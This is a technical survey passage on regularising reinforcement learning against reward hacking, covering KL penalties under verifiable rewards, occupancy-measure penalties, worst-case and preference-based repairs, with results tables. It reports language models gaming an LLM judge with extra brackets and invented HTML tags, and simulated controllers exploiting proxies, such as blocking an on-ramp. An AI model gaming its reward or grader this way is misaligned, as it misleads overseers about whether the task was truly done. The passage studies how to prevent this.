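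A KL penalty toward the reference is less necessary when the reward comes from an accurate check, because the check stays accurate however far the policy moves. The penalty can also outweigh the reward when solutions are long. If the policy diverges from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, the total divergence over a 5,000-token solution is 100 nats. With β = 0.05 and the penalty summed over tokens, this subtracts 5 from the reward, while a correct answer may add only 1. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every response.

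*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed reference with one updated every round. Three rounds of DPO were used to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve maths problems with Python code. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 77.5% before training, 79.9% with the fixed reference and 83.9% with the updated one. On competition problems, the figures were 46.1%, 48.0% and 51.2%. Xiong and colleagues suspect that updating helps because it removes the long-term penalty for moving away from the original model, and because a check on the answer is more accurate than a reward for general chat. However, they report the fixed reference only at a penalty coefficient of 0.1. Three rounds at 0.1 with an updated reference correspond to a single penalty of about 0.03, so a weaker fixed penalty might have closed some of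 the gap.

The updated model's outputs became less varied, which made the new data it generated less useful. Mixing in samples from the previous round's model raised accuracy on competition problems from 49.5% to 51.2%. Training also seems to have drawn on abilities the model already had, since the trained models and the SFT model solved about the same share of problems when given more than 16 attempts at each.

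Several things still limit drift without the KL penalty, although none of them pulls the policy back towards the original model. Clipping and small learning rates restrict each step, and training ends after a limited number of updates. The policy can only learn from solutions that it already sometimes produces. GRPO also learns nothing from a prompt once every sampled response gets the same reward, so a problem that the model always solves stops changing it. Clipping may have no effect, however. Ackermann and colleagues make one update per batch, so the policy is still identical to the copy that generated the data when they compute the gradient.

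Their experiments show how much the results depend on the accuracy of the reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with two sources of reward for correctness. One was a rule that compared the answer with the known solution. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the solution and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy in percent.

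| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty. Unregularised models had raised their scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The results for the larger model come from single runs, but this fall is too large to blame on chance. The researchers used β = 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less with the rule.

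Some problems remain even with an exact rule. On competition mathematics, a model trained without regularisation kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

Practice in 2026 remains divided. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero for rule-based rewards and cites recent work that does the same. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that when the verifier makes mistakes, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty keeps exploitation of the verifier rare only if the reference seldom exploits it and the divergence is small. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* describes another use for a fixed reference, as a baseline for learning from wrong answers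 alone. Its penalty on a wrong answer is large while the policy gives that answer at least as much probability as the reference does, and shrinks once the policy's probability falls well below the reference's.

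## Measuring distance by visited states in traffic, epidemic and glucose control

Even with a good fixed reference policy, the usual KL penalty compares only action probabilities. For a controller that acts many times in a row, where those actions lead matters more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise the controller for spending its time in different states from the reference policy. They test this in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, all of which have a safe reference policy.

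### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1(·) equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. A policy's average reward J(π, R) is the sum of μ_π(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function.

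Suppose a car can either keep driving or stop for good. At each step, the reference policy stops with probability 0.1% and a new policy with probability 2%. At γ = 0.99, the car spends 9% of its time stationary under the reference and 66% under the new policy. Suppose also that an insulin pump can deliver each dose through either of two identical valves. The reference uses the first valve 90% of the time and a new policy uses the second 90% of the time, but the patient's glucose level is the same under both.

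| Change | Average KL between actions, nats per step | KL between visited states, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops more often | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| Pump switches valves | 1.76 | 0 |

A penalty on the average action divergence would therefore be more than 100 times as large for the harmless change as for the dangerous one. Summing the discounted divergences instead of averaging them would help with the car, because the sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. But the sum for the harmless change to the pump would be 176 nats. Comparing occupancy over states and actions together would also count the switch of valves, at 1.76 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues also test a version based on states alone, which suits rewards that don't depend on the action.

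They prove that the problem remains when another common divergence between action distributions replaces the KL divergence. For any such penalty, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference. They choose the task's horizon after fixing the penalty, so the proof leaves open whether a penalty that grows with the horizon would work.

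For a language model that writes a single response, the summed action divergence equals the occupancy divergence, because each sequence of tokens leads to its own state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In the traffic simulation, the true reward favours short commutes, but the controller is trained on a proxy, the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. A controller trained on speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind the parked one never arrive.

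Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy by its behaviour under the reference policy. Let Z be the true reward R, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the states and actions that the reference visits, and let Z̃ be the proxy R̃ treated in the same way. The proxy is r-correlated if

E_ref[ Z̃ Z ] = r, with r > 0

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy can meet the definition and still be arbitrarily wrong in states that the reference never visits, such as a permanently blocked on-ramp. The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

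### Why the bound contains a chi-squared divergence

The danger comes from the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference, this part has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its average under a new policy is

Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)(Z̃ − rZ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the standard deviation of Z̃ − rZ under the reference, √(1 − r²), times the square root of

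χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence appears because a correlation gives information about variances, and χ² limits how far a change of distribution can shift the average of a quantity with known variance. The KL inequality used earlier for language models requires a bound on the average of an exponential, which a correlation does not provide.

Rearranging gives the lower bound on the change in true reward:

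( J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R) ) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) [ ( J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃) ) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

where σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 4. The proxy must then rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If it rises by 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 of its own standard deviation.

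Training therefore maximises J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²). The right-hand side of the bound is zero for the reference policy, so the exact maximiser earns at least as much true reward as the reference, though it may not earn more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

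In a large state space, nobody can calculate the occupancy measures directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. With perfect training, its output d(s, a) equals log( μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) ). Each round has four steps:

1. Run both the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of recordings.
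3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the policy's recordings.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1) from each proxy reward and update the policy with PPO.

The estimated ratio is exponential in d, so an error of 2 in d changes it by a factor of 7.4. The program therefore clips the penalty at each step and discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when averaging. Laidlaw and colleagues call the algorithm occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). It is unrelated to the language-model method described earlier, which has the same abbreviation.

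### Results in four simulations

The controllers had hand-written proxy rewards, so these experiments test the penalty, not preference learning. The researchers obtained the reference policy for the three realistic simulations by behaviour cloning. The fourth simulation is a gridworld, a small grid on which a simulated robot moves.

| Simulation | What the proxy gets wrong | Source of the reference policy |
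|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | A standard model of human driving |
| Epidemic | Omits the political cost of lockdown decisions | Hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of insulin before the patient's health | A conventional feedback controller |
| Tomato watering | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which all tomatoes look watered | A policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

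The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better. The occupancy penalties use states and actions together, and each penalty uses its best coefficient.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
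| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The action penalty prevented the disasters that occurred without a penalty, but in the epidemic and glucose simulations it left the controller no better than the reference. As in the car example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An action penalty strong enough to prevent this also blocks useful changes.

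In glucose control, nearly all of the gain came from measuring occupancy, and KL and χ² did about equally well. In the tomato task, most of the gain came from using χ². That task is weaker evidence for the method overall, because its reference came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, even the best version, a KL penalty on states alone, scored only −10.24, about a fifth of the way from the reference to the policy trained on the true reward.

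The coefficients were also hard to set without already knowing which values worked. In traffic, halving the best χ² coefficient made the results vary enormously between runs, and halving it again gave a median of −54.35. In glucose control, raising the coefficient to five times its best value gave −113.3, much worse than the reference policy. The exact maximiser could not do worse than the reference at that coefficient, because it equals σ_R̃, the largest value the theory requires. The divergence estimate was probably inaccurate, or the policy was not fully trained.

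### A worst-case version

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the original algorithm's discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were because it received only a few updates per round. As a result, the policy still visited states that the reference never did. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the controller's worst-case reward. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficients using the true reward, which a real developer would not have.

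Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward function that is r-correlated with the proxy. If x is the rise in the proxy, in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

r x − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − x²)

Subtracting x² removes the part of the shift in occupancy that the rise in the proxy already accounts for. With r = 0.8, χ² = 4 and x = 1.5, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to 0.41 standard deviations. Both bounds are positive exactly when x² > (1 − r²)χ², so they guarantee improvement for the same policies, but the new bound ranks policies more accurately by their worst case.

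In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method had the best worst-case reward, as expected since it optimises for that, and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case calculation leaves out trajectories with states that the reference never visited, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit. A developer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They searched for the r that gave the best worst-case reward and found 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for glucose.

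Large state spaces remain a problem for both methods. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average error of the estimated occupancy ratio. The bound is the sum of a fixed term and a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the second term takes 16 times as much data. When observations are camera images, almost every exact state is new, and the discriminator must estimate from similar images whether the reference policy would have reached it. In the epidemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no states outside the reference policy's range, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones.

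### When the reference is too far from good behaviour

This method requires a reference policy because the correlation, the threshold for reward hacking and the divergence are all defined in terms of the reference's behaviour. A controller with random weights could formally serve as the reference, but a proxy that is accurate for random movements may be useless for skilled ones.

Even a safe reference can be of little use if good behaviour lies far from it. Suppose the reference has a proxy reward of 0, a good policy has a reward of 2 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy has a reward of 10 at a distance of 10. With penalty strength λ, the good policy scores higher than the reference only if λ is below 0.5, and higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above 1.33, so no value of λ selects the good policy.

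Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this conflict in four gridworlds. They trained the reference policy in a version of each task where hacking was impossible. They made the policies random in two ways, either by giving better actions higher probabilities or by usually taking the best action and occasionally a random one. The table shows the share of ten runs in which the best policy ranked above both the reference and the hacking policy for some λ, with distance measured as √χ² between occupancy measures.

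| Gridworld | Better actions more likely | Best action, occasionally random |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | 0% | 60% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 40% |
| Watering tomatoes | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% |

The test compares only three policies, so training might still find another that safely improves on the reference. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers added randomness. Still, they suggest that Laidlaw and colleagues' success in the tomato experiment was due in large part to a reference that was already close to the best policy.

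Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no safe reference policy. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains one copy of the controller with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. Controllers trained this way performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

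The method needs initial data free of hacking. Data from random movements were enough for the robots, but the gridworlds required data from a safe version of the task. If the program learns from the initial data to rate a hack highly, the check will not reject that hack. Much of the protection seems to come from the initial data, since freezing the reward model learned from them worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

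People's preferences can also correct the proxy reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider tasks where the available reference policy is too poor to stay close to, so they use it only for comparison. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference's. They then train a network to learn a correction that is added to the proxy. The loss discourages corrections where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, and otherwise favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one.

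If the policy blocks an on-ramp and the reference merely drives badly, comparing them can still show that the proxy overrates blocking. On reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preferences. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the experiments did not test how well human judgments would repair a proxy.
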